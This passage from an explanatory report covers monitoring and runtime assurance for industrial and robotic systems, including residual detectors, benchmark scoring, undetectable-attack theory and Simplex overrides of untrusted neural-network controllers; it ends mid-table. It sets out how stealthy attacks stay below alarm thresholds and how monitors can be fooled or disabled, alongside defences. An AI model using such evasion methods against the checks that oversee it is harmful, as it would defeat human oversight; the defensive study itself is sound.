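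The monitor must also be isolated from the program it watches, and its inputs must be correct and complete. Schneider points out that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, and a rule about sending has to cover them all. For the vehicle, "moving" must include rolling down a ramp with the motor off, which a monitor that watched only the motor commands would not detect.

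### Limits set by engineers and baselines learned from data

Deriving rules takes time and knowledge of the process. Software can instead learn a baseline by recording normal operation for a few weeks, then treat anything unusual as suspicious. The baseline can include patterns that nobody thought to write down, such as a pump that always runs longer on Mondays. But it describes what the system has done, which may differ from what its owner intended.

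A baseline drawn from recent readings may also change along with an attack. Suppose the waterworks compares each day's tank level with the average of the previous 30 days and raises an alarm if they differ by more than 20 centimetres. If an attacker raises the set point by 1 centimetre a day, the level stays only about 15 centimetres above that average, so the alarm never sounds. Without the float switch, water starting at 4 metres would reach the top of the 5-metre tank after 100 days. The float switch at 4.7 metres would shut off the inflow on day 70, because its limit is based on the tank's height rather than recent readings.

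A baseline can be wrong from the start if somebody interferes with the system during recording. At Maroochy, a baseline recorded in February 2000 would have included idle pumps and missing alarms as normal behaviour.

Freezing the baseline stops the slow attack from shifting it, but legitimate changes, such as a new housing estate increasing the town's demand for water, then cause false alarms. A sensible compromise is to let the software propose a new baseline and have an engineer compare it with the original as well as last month's before accepting it.

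Engineered limits also go out of date. If worn brakes slow the vehicle at only 1.5 m/s², it needs 4.75 metres instead of 3.88. But an engineer can trace the number back to an assumption about the brakes and test it, whereas a learned baseline may have no such assumption to test.

The two approaches can also work together. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* describes a system that records where people stand around a robot, maps the areas they use and proposes new protective zones. The system still calculates the permitted speed and safety distance for the layout. If technicians visit one corner only every three months, a month of recording would show it as empty, so somebody who knows the maintenance schedule should review the proposal. Ross and colleagues include both loss margins and anomaly detection in their design principles. An owner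 could use engineered limits to prevent the losses and a learned baseline to flag unusual behaviour within those limits.

### What nobody can write down in full

Good judgement in unforeseen situations is much harder to specify. The warehouse vehicle may encounter a person lying on the floor, a leaking drum, or a worker waving it away from a shelf that is about to fall. Engineers can add a rule for each of these, but the vehicle will still encounter situations that no rule covers. Leveson and Thomas expect teams to revise their list of hazards during the analysis, but this helps only with situations that somebody has imagined or already seen.

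A system can also satisfy a written rule in an unwanted way. Parma and colleagues' fast controller kept the robot away from people partly by leaving its planned path, which could bring it into contact with nearby equipment or confuse the person beside it. They added a second rule limiting how far the arm could stray from that path. The average path error fell by 63 percent in simulation and by about half in a trial on a real robot.

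Some rules conflict. During a fire, the separation rule would make the warehouse vehicle stop as people ran towards it, and it might then block their way out. A rule against ever stopping in an exit aisle would require it to move among running people. As with the overheating pump, the owner has to decide beforehand which rule takes priority, or keep the vehicle out of exit aisles.

A partial specification still protects against a lot, because it applies no matter why the system acts as it does. As long as the distance measurement is accurate and the brakes work, the separation rule holds whether the vehicle is acting on a valid order, a poisoned model or a misleading sign on the wall. It would not stop the vehicle from delivering the wrong pallet at a safe speed. Preventing that takes a separate rule, which is often simple. At the waterworks, for example, a barcode reader on the acid rack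 could keep a gate shut against any container labelled hypochlorite, whatever led the robot to choose that rack.

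## How well can monitoring detect a departure from intended behaviour?

The warehouse vehicle can keep its distance from people only if it measures its speed and position correctly. If wear or tampering makes its wheel sensor read low, the vehicle travels too fast while its log shows a normal speed. Physics-based detection looks for such errors by comparing each measurement with a prediction from a physical model or a second sensor.

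### From a residual to an alarm

Suppose the vehicle measures its speed with a sensor that counts wheel turns and a laser scanner that tracks how fast the racks go by. The difference between the two speeds is the residual, *r*. Where there is only one sensor, a model can supply the second value. For a tank, for example, software can predict the next level from the current level and the flows in and out.

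The simplest test raises an alarm when a single residual exceeds a limit. It reacts at once to a large error but ignores a small one, however long it lasts. A cumulative test, usually called CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), adds the residuals up:

*S*(next) = max(0, *S* + |*r*| − *b*)

*S* starts at zero, and the software updates it with every sample. The allowance *b* covers the ordinary disagreement between two healthy sensors. Because *S* can't fall below zero, a long period of agreement doesn't offset a later error. When *S* exceeds a threshold, the software raises an alarm and resets *S* to zero.

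The vehicle compares its two speeds ten times a second, with *b* at 0.05 m/s and a threshold of 0.5. Ignoring noise, a wheel sensor that reads 0.30 m/s low adds 0.25 to *S* at each sample. *S* rises to 0.25, then 0.50, then 0.75, so the alarm sounds at the third sample. An error of 0.06 m/s adds only 0.01 each time, so the alarm takes about five seconds to sound.

Real sensors are noisy, so engineers must choose *b* and the threshold from data. In *Attacks Against Process Control Systems*, Cárdenas, Amin and colleagues (2011) simulated a chemical reactor 10,000 times without attacks and set *b* for each sensor slightly above the average residual. They found that as the threshold rises, detection time increases proportionally while the number of false alarms falls exponentially. This favourable trade-off helps explain why the method is still in use. *Unmasking Stealthy Attacks on Nonlinear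 DAE Models of Power Grids* (2025) uses it, tuned on historical residuals, because it is more sensitive to small persistent errors than a test on single samples.

A monitor can also predict a vehicle's motion from the vehicle's own commands. If the warehouse vehicle is travelling at 2.0 m/s and is commanded to brake at 2.0 m/s² for half a second, it should then be travelling at 1.0 m/s. If both speed sensors show 1.8 m/s, either the brakes have failed or both sensors are wrong. The 2018 conference paper *Detecting attacks against robotic vehicles*, which *Developing a Strong CPS Defender* (2025) cites, calls this a "control invariant" approach. The approach needs a good model of how the vehicle responds, and a heavy pallet or a worn tyre changes that response. *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes an accurate model of normal behaviour as hard to build, and combines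 equations of motion with a learned component that accounts for ordinary variation.

### How much harm can stay below the threshold

A steady speed error of 0.05 m/s adds nothing to *S*, so it never raises the alarm. Its effect on braking is small, since at 2.05 m/s instead of 2.0 the vehicle needs about 0.11 metres more separation from a person, roughly half of its 0.2-metre margin. The effect on navigation is much worse if the vehicle works out its position by adding up its speed over time, because the estimate is off by 3 metres after a minute and the vehicle may be in the wrong aisle.

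Cárdenas and colleagues' equations imply that, as long as no alarm sounds, the residuals over *n* samples can't add up to more than the threshold plus *n* × *b*. If the laser scanner is right and only the wheel sensor is wrong, the vehicle's undetected position error after *t* seconds is therefore at most 0.05 + 0.05*t* metres, or 3.05 metres after a minute. This limit grows with time whatever the threshold, so the vehicle also needs an absolute check on its position, such as markers at known places on the floor. If it passes a marker every ten seconds, the undetected error between markers can't exceed 0.55 metres.

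Whether a bound like this is good enough depends on how quickly the process becomes dangerous. Cárdenas and colleagues' reactor normally ran at 2,700 kilopascals and became unsafe above 3,000. Without a detector, the most damaging false pressure reading took about 20 hours to push the real pressure over the limit. Their cumulative test detected attacks within a couple of hours and gave no false alarms in 1,000 simulated 40-hour runs. In one example, where the sensor reported half the true pressure, the alarm came at hour 10.7 of the run. Without it, the pressure would have reached the limit at hour 23.2.

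They then assumed an attacker who knew the model and the thresholds and never triggered an alarm. Even so, the pressure stayed within the safe limit. This is encouraging, but the test used a simulation of a slow, well-designed reactor, and they warn that many large control systems are less resilient.

Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues ran similar tests on real equipment in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (2016). They used the Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT), a room-sized plant in Singapore that purifies water in six stages. One stage adds acid, and water with a pH below 5 damages the plant's membranes and pipes. In an early trial, the acid pump kept running while its reported status was off. The cumulative test detected this, but the single-sample test did not.

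An attacker with full knowledge of the detector took more than five minutes to push the pH below 5 without an alarm when the detector used the most detailed of three models, and less than three minutes when it used either of the others. The attack eventually succeeded against all three, so the detector gave operators a few more minutes but not lasting protection.

The results for a tank in the same plant were better, partly because engineers can predict its level accurately from the flows. The water could rise 0.3 metres above the high-level mark before reaching the rim. In 20 undetected attacks averaging 40 minutes, the single-sample test prevented a spill only when the threshold was so low that false alarms became frequent. The cumulative test prevented a spill with a threshold that gave a false alarm about every 170 minutes.

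Urbina and colleagues argue that a detection rate is useless against this kind of attacker, who is assumed never to be detected. They propose two other measures: the most harm an undetected attack can do per unit of time, and the average time between false alarms. An owner can act on both. For example, if an undetected attack would need at least two hours to make a tank overflow, somebody can check the level by eye every hour.

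The ordinary controller also affects the bound. In Urbina and colleagues' simulation of a power grid, an attacker who controlled an actuator could hold the frequency away from 60 hertz if the controller responded only in proportion to the error. Adding an integral term, as in PID control, brought the frequency back. The frequency could still deviate temporarily, and a sudden deviation of more than 0.5 hertz can ruin generators. The integral term gave no lasting protection against a false sensor reading, because the controller was then correcting an error that didn't exist.

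### The burden of false alarms

One false alarm every 170 minutes is about eight a day for a single tank. The vehicle's rate is similar. If its detector has a false-alarm probability of 1 in 100,000 per sample and takes ten samples a second, or 864,000 a day, it would raise about 8.6 false alarms a day. A fleet of 50 vehicles would raise 432 a day.

If each alarm takes ten minutes to investigate, the fleet needs 72 hours of staff time every day. If somebody attacks one vehicle a year and the detector catches the attack, about one alarm in 158,000 is real, and staff will probably have stopped checking alarms by the time it occurs. Reducing false alarms to one a week for the whole fleet would require a false-alarm probability of about 1 in 300 million per sample.

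Many of these alarms have a physical cause. For example, a wheel that slips on a wet patch turns faster than the vehicle moves, which produces a real residual without an attack. To reduce false alarms, the owner could raise the threshold from 0.5 to 1.0. This would delay the alarm for a 0.30 m/s error from the third sample to the fifth, but it would raise the bound on hidden position error after a minute only from 3.05 to 3.10 metres. Doubling *b* would also reduce false alarms, but it would raise the bound to 6.05 metres. Raising the threshold is therefore the better first step for an owner with too many alarms.

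Laboratory results are a poor guide to this burden of false alarms, because a testbed runs under steadier conditions than a working plant. Urbina and colleagues recorded more than 200 gigabytes of traffic at a large American water utility with over 100 controllers, and calculated what attacks on the recorded signals could have achieved. The cumulative test again did better, and so did models that predicted one signal partly from another that normally moves with it. But the study only compared settings with up to about 1,000 seconds between false alarms. At that upper limit, one signal would produce about 86 false alarms a day, and the utility had thousands of signals.

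### What the benchmark scores are worth

Most newer detectors learn normal behaviour from data, and researchers usually test them on recordings from SWaT. The review *Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (2025) calls these recordings a de facto standard. The best-known one covers 51 sensors and actuators over seven days of normal operation and four days of attacks. *PhaseNet++* (2026) counts 36 attacks in it, while *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) counts 41.

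Researchers first derived invariants by hand from the plant's design, then wrote software to extract them from records of normal operation. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) cites an audit by Cho and colleagues in which extracted invariants flagged only 13 to 16 of the 36 attacks in these data. The missed attacks affected stages without enough meters or changed the process by less than its normal variation. Better software can't recover information that no sensor collected, so an owner with too few meters needs to add another.

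Many learned detectors have far higher published scores, but part of the difference comes from the scoring method. Researchers often use the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged samples that belong to an attack) with recall (the share of attack samples that the detector flags). Under a common convention called point adjustment, a detector that flags one sample of an attack gets credit for flagging every sample in that attack.

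Point adjustment can give a high score even to a detector that flags 1 percent of samples at random. About 12 percent of the 450,000 samples in SWaT's attack recording belong to attacks. If the 36 attacks were equally long, each would last about 1,500 samples, and the random detector would almost certainly flag at least one sample in each. Point adjustment would then count every attack sample as detected, raising the detector's F1 score from about 0.02 to about 0.97. *Modeling Normal Is All You Need* (2026) reports from earlier work that a random score beat every leading model under point adjustment on SWaT and on WADI, a related water-distribution testbed. With stricter scoring, simple baselines beat elaborate models.

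Point adjustment inflates scores most when attacks are long, which is how *RoCA* (2025) explains the inflated scores on SWaT. In *SRLR* (2025), which tested detectors on a power-grid control system, point adjustment raised a weak detector's F1 score only from 0.34 to 0.35. A high adjusted score is therefore not always misleading, but readers need the unadjusted score to tell.

Newer metrics are better, though researchers can still misuse them. *Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) tested them on six general collections of time series, not including SWaT. In a single run, a random detector rarely came close to the best real one. When researchers could report the best of several runs, some of the metrics gave the random detector high scores, one of them after only three runs. Lyu recommends reporting a single run or disclosing how many there were. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for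 Industrial Control Systems* (2026) adds that the ranking of detectors can change substantially with the metric, the tuning and the evaluation rules.

The proportion of attacks in the test data also matters. *PhaseNet++* avoids point adjustment and sets its threshold so that about 1 percent of normal samples exceed it. Suppose a detector with that false-alarm rate flags 95 percent of attack samples. The share of its alarms that are real would be:

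| Data | Attack samples | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| SWaT samples used by *Ti-iLSTM* (2026) | 45% | 99% |
| Test set used by *PhaseNet++* | 21% | 96% |
| Full SWaT attack recording | 12% | 93% |
| A plant under attack for one hour a year | 0.01% | 1% |

*Ti-iLSTM* also trains its model on labelled attacks, which few owners have for their own plants. But it then evaluates the model on WADI without retraining, which is a harder and more useful test.

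These data provide little evidence about how often a detector would raise false alarms. A detector that raised no alarms during seven normal days could still average up to three false alarms a week, at 95 percent confidence. Longer recordings from working plants would help more than another model, but owners seldom release them. Vardhan and colleagues list the scarcity of datasets among the field's open gaps.

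### Attacks that no monitor can detect

Cárdenas and colleagues based their approach on the idea that attackers may hide their methods but "cannot hide their final goal", because the process itself has to change. Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, worked out when this fails. They considered systems described by linear equations and an attacker who knows everything about them. Let *y*(*x*, *u*, *t*) be the measurements at time *t* when the system starts in state *x* and *u* is the attack. The attack is undetectable if there are two starting states, *x*₁ and *x*₂, such that

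*y*(*x*₁, *u*, *t*) = *y*(*x*₂, 0, *t*) at all times *t*.

The attacked system produces exactly the measurements that an untouched system could have produced from a different starting point. A monitor that sees only these measurements therefore cannot distinguish the two, whatever software it runs.

Suppose somebody draws 5 cubic metres an hour from the town's water tank through an unmetered pipe and also controls the level reading. They can make the reading show the level the tank would have had without the theft, which agrees with both flow meters. Pasqualetti and colleagues demonstrated an undetectable theft from a reservoir in a standard model of a water network. In the town's 100-square-metre tank, the real level drops 5 centimetres an hour. A separately wired float switch half a metre below the normal level would reveal the loss after ten hours, so the hidden loss could not exceed 50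 cubic metres.

The result also shows why a monitor should check how readings change over time. A monitor that only checks whether simultaneous readings agree can't detect any attack that changes the process without falsifying the readings, because the readings all accurately reflect the changed state. A monitor that compares readings with how the process should develop can detect many of these attacks. For example, the tank's invariant would reveal the theft if the thief couldn't alter the level reading.

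The theory assumes exact measurements, so it understates the problem, because real noise gives an attacker some extra room to hide. It is also too pessimistic about attackers, few of whom know every parameter of a plant and control the readings they need. Urbina and colleagues add that tampering with an actuator is harder to hide than falsifying a sensor reading, because the attacker can't fully predict how the process will respond. The theorem is most useful at the design stage, when engineers can calculate which combinations of compromised devices would allow an undetectable attack and add a sensor to make the worst ones detectable.

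### What independent sensors and watermarks add

Identifying which sensor is wrong takes more sensors than detecting that one is. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that some attack on *k* components can't be traced to those components if and only if some attack on at most 2*k* components can't be detected. If several sensors measure the same quantity without noise, comparing them reveals an attack unless all of them are compromised, but it identifies the false ones only if they are fewer than half. For example, the vehicle can detect a disagreement between two laser scanners, but it needs a third to identify which one is wrong, and this works only if the other two are right.

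The calculation becomes large for a whole plant. In a system with 100 state variables and measurements, checking every combination of up to three compromised components takes about 1.2 billion tests. In their companion paper, Pasqualetti and colleagues design monitors that detect every detectable attack, but they show that identifying the attacked component is computationally hard. An operator may therefore get a reliable alarm without learning which component was attacked.

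These counts don't hold for sensors that share a network or a password. A different kind of measurement is usually more independent. *ViSTR-GP* (2025) uses an overhead camera to check the movements of an industrial robot, because an attacker who alters the robot's program or settings may leave the robot's logs looking normal. Qadeer, Murguia and colleagues found in experiments on a water treatment system that measurements at a later stage could reveal an attack on an earlier one, because the water carries the effect downstream.

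Noise from existing sensors may also help reveal a substituted signal, because each sensor has its own pattern of noise, which the substitute may lack. An abstract listed by CPS-VO, an online archive of research on cyber-physical systems, describes a method that identified many sensors at SWaT and WADI from their noise with more than 90 percent accuracy. The method also detected attacks designed to evade statistical detectors. But a test that is right 95 percent of the time and runs once a minute makes 72 mistakes a day, so even a fairly accurate method can produce many false alarms.

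Watermarking adds a small random signal to the controller's commands and checks that the measurements respond to it. The warehouse vehicle, for example, could vary its speed by a few centimetres a second in a pattern that only the monitor knows. The laser scanner should show the same pattern a moment later. Readings recorded yesterday would contain yesterday's pattern instead of the current one, so watermarking exposes replayed readings like those Stuxnet used.

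Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that watermarking, which adds a test signal, makes no difference to whether an undetectable attack exists. In a linear system the effects of the attack and the test signal add up, so the expected pattern can still appear in measurements that are false in other ways. The test signal also disturbs the process for as long as it is applied. A larger signal is easier to recognise through noise but disturbs the process more, and *Grounds for Suspicion* (2021) warns that the loss of control performance may be unacceptable in safety-critical systems. An owner who can afford only one addition to the warehouse vehicle would do better with the floor markers, which limit the position error whether it comes from a replayed signal, a false reading or a worn wheel.

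## How can a system be kept safe when its main controller cannot be trusted?

Floor markers can show that the warehouse vehicle is in the wrong aisle, but an alarm alone won't stop it from driving into a rack. With runtime assurance, a trusted monitor overrides an untrusted controller before the system crosses a limit. A controller is untrusted if nobody has enough evidence to rely on it, perhaps because it is a neural network or because an intruder may have altered it.

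### A simple controller in reserve

The best-known form of runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in the 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". It switches between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one, so that the system has the features of the first and the safety of the second (Crenshaw, 2008).

In the warehouse vehicle, it would have four parts:

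- a capable, untrusted controller: the neural network that chooses the route and drives
- a simple, trusted controller: a short program that cuts the motor and applies the brakes
- a monitor that measures the vehicle's speed and the distance to the nearest obstacle
- a switching rule that determines which controller's commands reach the motor and brakes

Engineers have to verify only the last three. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) that engineers needn't repeat the verification when the main controller changes. The owner could retrain the neural network every week without re-examining the emergency stop, provided the vehicle's brakes, top speed and maximum load stay the same. Hobbs and colleagues add that runtime assurance doesn't remove the need for some confidence in the main controller. If the network kept steering at racks,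 the vehicle would be safe but would brake constantly.

### When the override must begin

The backup controller has to take over before the vehicle breaks a limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything, so its state is still allowed, but no driver could prevent the crash. A state is safe only if the backup controller can keep the system within its limits from then on.

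*R* stands for the set of all such recoverable states. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the Simplex switching rule in this form:

- If the main controller's command would lead to a next state inside *R*, the command goes through unchanged.
- Otherwise, the backup controller's command replaces it.

For the warehouse vehicle and a stationary obstacle, *R* contains every combination of speed *v* and distance *d* for which

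*d* ≥ 0.3*v* + *v*²/(2 × 2.0) + 0.2

This is the separation rule for people, but it leaves out the distance the person walks. At 2.0 m/s, the override must begin no closer than 0.6 + 1.0 + 0.2 = 1.8 metres from the obstacle. If the scanner first detects the obstacle at 3.0 metres, the vehicle has 1.2 metres to spare, which it covers in 0.6 seconds.

The rule tests the next state because the monitor checks the vehicle only at intervals. At ten checks a second, the vehicle moves 0.2 metres between checks. At 1.9 metres it is still inside *R*, but by the next check it would be at 1.7 metres, so the override must begin immediately.

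The formula also assumes that the vehicle holds a steady speed until the brakes respond. A compromised controller could accelerate the vehicle during those 0.3 seconds. At 1.0 m/s², the vehicle would reach 2.3 m/s and need about 2.17 metres instead of 1.8. Engineers should either use the larger distance or make the monitor cut the motor's power immediately.

Engineers can work out the vehicle's recoverable states beforehand because they fit into one formula. For an aircraft above hills, it is often easier to simulate the recovery manoeuvre in flight, starting from the current position. Hobbs and colleagues note that such predictions become more sensitive to noise the further ahead they reach.

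Overestimating *R* is dangerous, while underestimating it makes the monitor intervene unnecessarily. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, tried to reduce such interventions without heavy onboard computing. They calculated recoverable regions in advance for many conditions, then had the robot assemble the region for its current situation from those results. Their system could also choose among several backup controllers. It kept a real wheeled robot within safe limits while a controller trained to imitate examples drove it.

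The switching decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst. A safety calculation has to use the worst case, but the warehouse vehicle would travel only about 8 millimetres in that time.

### Slowing down gradually

Full braking is abrupt. Control barrier functions, the subject of an overview of that name, *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), allow a gentler kind of override. They start from a margin *h*, which is positive inside the limits, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (2018) defines the safe set as the states where *h* ≥ 0. To keep the system there, a filter allows only commands that satisfy

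d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*

where d*h*/d*t* is the rate at which the margin changes and *α* is a positive constant. A large margin may shrink quickly, a small one only slowly, and a margin of zero can't shrink at all. A margin that starts at *h*(0) therefore never falls below *h*(0)e^(−*αt*), which is always positive.

For the vehicle, let *h* be the distance to the obstacle minus the 0.2-metre margin. Because the obstacle is stationary, *h* shrinks at the vehicle's own speed, and the condition becomes *v* ≤ *α*(*d* − 0.2). If *α* is 1 per second and the neural network keeps asking for 2.0 m/s, the filter has this effect:

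| Distance to the obstacle | Highest speed allowed | Speed the filter passes on |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 m | 2.8 m/s | 2.0 m/s |
| 2.2 m | 2.0 m/s | 2.0 m/s |
| 1.2 m | 1.0 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| 0.7 m | 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| 0.2 m | 0 | 0 |

The filter outputs the allowed command closest to the network's command, so it changes nothing until the vehicle is near the obstacle.

The choice of *α* depends on the brakes. To follow this table, the vehicle must decelerate at *α* × *v*, which at 2.0 m/s is 2.0 m/s², the most it can manage. If *α* were 2, the vehicle could keep its full speed until it was 1.2 metres away, but would then have to slow at 4.0 m/s². The brakes also take 0.3 seconds to respond, so the vehicle should begin slowing at about 2.8 metres instead of 2.2. That is a metre earlier than for the emergency stop, but the ride is smoother.

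Measurement errors weaken the guarantee but don't remove it. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a disturbed system stays within a set somewhat larger than the intended one. If the wheel sensor reads 0.05 m/s low, an error too small to trigger the vehicle's alarm, the vehicle can end up 5 centimetres inside its margin, leaving 15 centimetres of it.

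Engineers disagree about whether a Simplex switch or a barrier filter runs more smoothly in practice. Hobbs and colleagues associate the Simplex switch with rapid back-and-forth changes, called chatter, and say that barrier filters avoid it. Jäger and colleagues report that small fluctuations near the boundary turn the barrier condition on and off, which wears out the actuators. Either design can chatter, depending on sensor noise and on how engineers build the override. Jäger and colleagues also warn that a barrier filter may not find a command that satisfies all its conditions, or may not find one in time, in which case the vehicle would still need its emergency stop.

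Latching is one remedy for chatter in Simplex. It keeps the backup in control until the system meets a separate release condition, such as a manual reset. It also stops a compromised controller from regaining control after each override, which is why the pump's flow switch needs a manual reset.

### How this differs from a safety instrumented system

The separate float switch in the town's water tank is a simple safety instrumented system, and it also protects against a controller that nobody can fully trust. Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum present separating safety from control as a way to make software-intensive systems less complex in *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity*. Simplex is based on the same reasoning.

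A safety instrumented system usually has a fixed threshold and leaves the process in the safe state. Runtime assurance can use a limit that depends on the current state, keep the system working under the backup controller, and later return control to the main one.

The warehouse vehicle needs a moving limit. If it had to stop 1.8 metres from any object regardless of speed, it could never reach a shelf to collect a pallet. At 0.4 m/s it needs only 0.12 + 0.04 + 0.2 = 0.36 metres, so a limit based on speed lets it creep up to the shelf.

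The water tank needs only a fixed threshold. Even if inflow exceeds outflow by 100 cubic metres an hour, the level rises only a metre an hour, so a float switch at 4.7 metres leaves 18 minutes before the water reaches the 5-metre rim. Owners of slow processes gain little from replacing such a switch with predictive software.

### The time budget

Any override has to satisfy the same basic condition:

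detection time + decision time + action time < time for the hazard to develop

At 2.0 m/s, the vehicle would cover the distance from 3.0 metres to its 0.2-metre margin in 1.4 seconds. The brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond. Braking then lasts one second and covers 1.0 metre, which the vehicle would cover in 0.5 seconds at 2.0 m/s. Subtracting 0.3 and 0.5 from 1.4 leaves 0.6 seconds for detection and decision, the same result as before.

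This rules out some defences. The cumulative test described earlier takes about five seconds to detect a speed error of 0.06 m/s, and in that time the vehicle travels 10 metres. A worker who needs ten seconds to look at a screen and press a button would be slower still. The override should therefore depend directly on speed and distance, without waiting for an attack to be confirmed.

When the pump runs against a closed valve, there is much more time to respond, because the trapped water takes about 13 minutes to reach 90 degrees. That is long enough for a technician in the pump room to intervene, but not for one asleep at home, so the flow switch is still worth having.

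When the override can't begin in time, driving more slowly often helps more than buying a faster computer. At 1.0 m/s, the vehicle needs only 0.75 metres to stop, including its margin. If it detects an obstacle at 3.0 metres, 2.25 seconds remain before the override must begin, almost four times as long as at full speed.

### What an attacker must not be able to change

*An Analytical Framework for Control Synthesis of Cyber-Physical Systems with Safety Guarantee* (2022) points out that Simplex and similar designs assume that all the components won't fail together, which may be false in a malicious attack. The Triton intruders, for instance, went after the safety system itself. For the vehicle, the argument holds only if the owner protects four things:

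| What needs protection | A possible attack | A possible defence |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor's code and limits | Changing the stopping distance from 1.8 to 0.8 metres in an update | A separate processor that accepts changes only while an engineer holds a key switch on the vehicle |
| The monitor's sensors | Making the scanner report obstacles as further away than they are | A scanner that the main controller cannot reach, and a contact bumper as a second check |
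| The monitor's power | Cutting or draining the supply | Brakes that springs close when the power fails |
| The path to the motor and brakes | Blocking the brake command or sending a contrary one | A direct wire that cuts the motor's power, with no network in between |

False sensor readings are the hardest of these to rule out. If the scanner reports the obstacle as half a metre further away than it is, the override begins when the vehicle is only 1.3 metres from it. The vehicle covers 0.6 metres before the brakes respond and brakes for the remaining 0.7, so it hits the obstacle at about 1.1 m/s even though the monitor's program worked correctly. A bumper would also react too late to prevent this collision, but it would at least stop the vehicle from continuing to drive forward after the impact.

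The monitor also needs a rule for its own failures. Hobbs and colleagues describe checks for readings outside a reasonable range and for missing "heartbeats", the signals a component sends at regular intervals to show that it is running. In the fighter-aircraft system they describe, the automatic recovery stays off if a supporting subsystem has failed. That is sensible when a conscious pilot can take over and a wrong manoeuvre could fly the aircraft into the ground. But it means an attacker who can fake a failure can switch the protection off. A driverless vehicle at ground level should instead stop when the heartbeat disappears.

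The World Economic Forum recommends hardware-enforced limits and mechanical overrides that operate independently of the AI's decisions. A speed governor on the motor, for example, couldn't detect an obstacle, but it would still limit the speed if the scanner gave a false reading.

### Versions of Simplex designed for attacks

Early Simplex designs ran the main controller, the backup controller and the switching logic on one processor and operating system, according to *Software Fault Tolerance for Cyber-Physical Systems via Full System Restart* (2018). An intruder with control of that operating system could have disabled the backup and the switching logic. A later version, System-Level Simplex, put these two parts on dedicated hardware.

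Mohan, Bak and colleagues (2012), in *S3A*, adapted this version to defend against malware after the discovery of Stuxnet. Their trusted hardware checked both the state of the physical equipment and how long the main controller's program took to run. Control programs usually take a very predictable time, so added instructions cause a detectable delay. On a prototype that balanced an upright pendulum, the check detected changes in running time as small as 0.6 microseconds. An attacker who imitated the normal timing would still face the physical limits that the backup enforces.

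The design depends on assumptions that suited industrial controllers in 2012 better than they suit robots now. Mohan and colleagues assumed that only authorised engineers could touch the trusted hardware, and that owners rarely updated the main controller and never remotely. They also assumed that its programs were simple and had predictable running times. A neural network with poisoned weights may do exactly as many calculations as a clean one. The timing check would then miss the poisoning, though the physical limits would still apply.

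*Systemization of Knowledge* (2025) describes BlueBox, which puts a formally verified safety controller for drones and other vehicles on isolated hardware. The controller vetoes commands that would flip a drone or take it outside a permitted area, then switches to its own safe routine.

Other designs restart the controller to clear out malware. *A Timing-Based Framework for Designing Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems under Safety Constraint* (2022) describes one of them, YOLO, which restarts at regular intervals and has no second controller. YOLO relies on inertia to keep the equipment safe during each restart. A ten-second restart would hardly affect the water tank, but the warehouse vehicle at full speed would travel 20 metres without control. A restart also leaves the original weakness in place, so an intruder may return. With System-Level Simplex, the backup can keep control while the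 main computer restarts.

### What flight records show

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) probably has the most impressive operating record. The untrusted controller is a human pilot, who may faint or lose track of the ground. The system predicts the path of an emergency recovery and compares it with a stored terrain map. If that path would come too close to the ground, the system rolls the aircraft level and pulls up.

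In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in an F-16 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues report that the aircraft fell from more than 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio from another aircraft. Auto GCAS recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, though the counts may only differ because they were made at different times. Both organisations helped develop the system, but when an aircraft avoids a crash while its pilot is unconscious, that is fairly convincing evidence that the system works. The US Navy will also install Auto GCAS on its Super Hornets and Growlers,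 according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

Part of this success comes from limiting when the system intervenes. The developers' priorities, in order, were to do no harm, avoid interfering with the pilot and prevent collisions. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The developers decided from the results that an automatic recovery would not count as a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. The pilot can also interrupt a recovery or turn the system off.

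If the pilot of a small civil aircraft is incapacitated, Garmin's Autoland takes full control and lands at a suitable airport. Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, reports only one recorded activation in a real emergency. SlashGear's *First Emergency 'Autoland'* describes that flight, which took place in December 2025. A Beechcraft with two pilots lost cabin pressure, and air traffic control couldn't reach them. Autoland landed the aircraft near Denver, and the owner said the pilots had been ready to take back control. One success in one attempt is statistically consistent with a success rate as low as 5 percent, so confidence in Autoland has to come mainly from its certification and testing.

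All these emergencies came from faults or human limits, and nobody was falsifying the altitude reading or altering the terrain map. Jäger and colleagues also tested their robot with injected faults, not against an attacker trying to deceive it. The flight records are therefore good evidence that a simple backup can take over in time, but weak evidence that it would survive a deliberate attempt to disable it. Owners have little evidence about such attacks beyond laboratory work such as Mohan and colleagues' pendulum.

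### Choosing what the backup does

Stopping is only one possible response, and its effect depends on the equipment. The table compares the warehouse vehicle with a multirotor delivery drone and a chemical reactor whose contents give off heat.

| Response | Warehouse vehicle | Drone | Chemical reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
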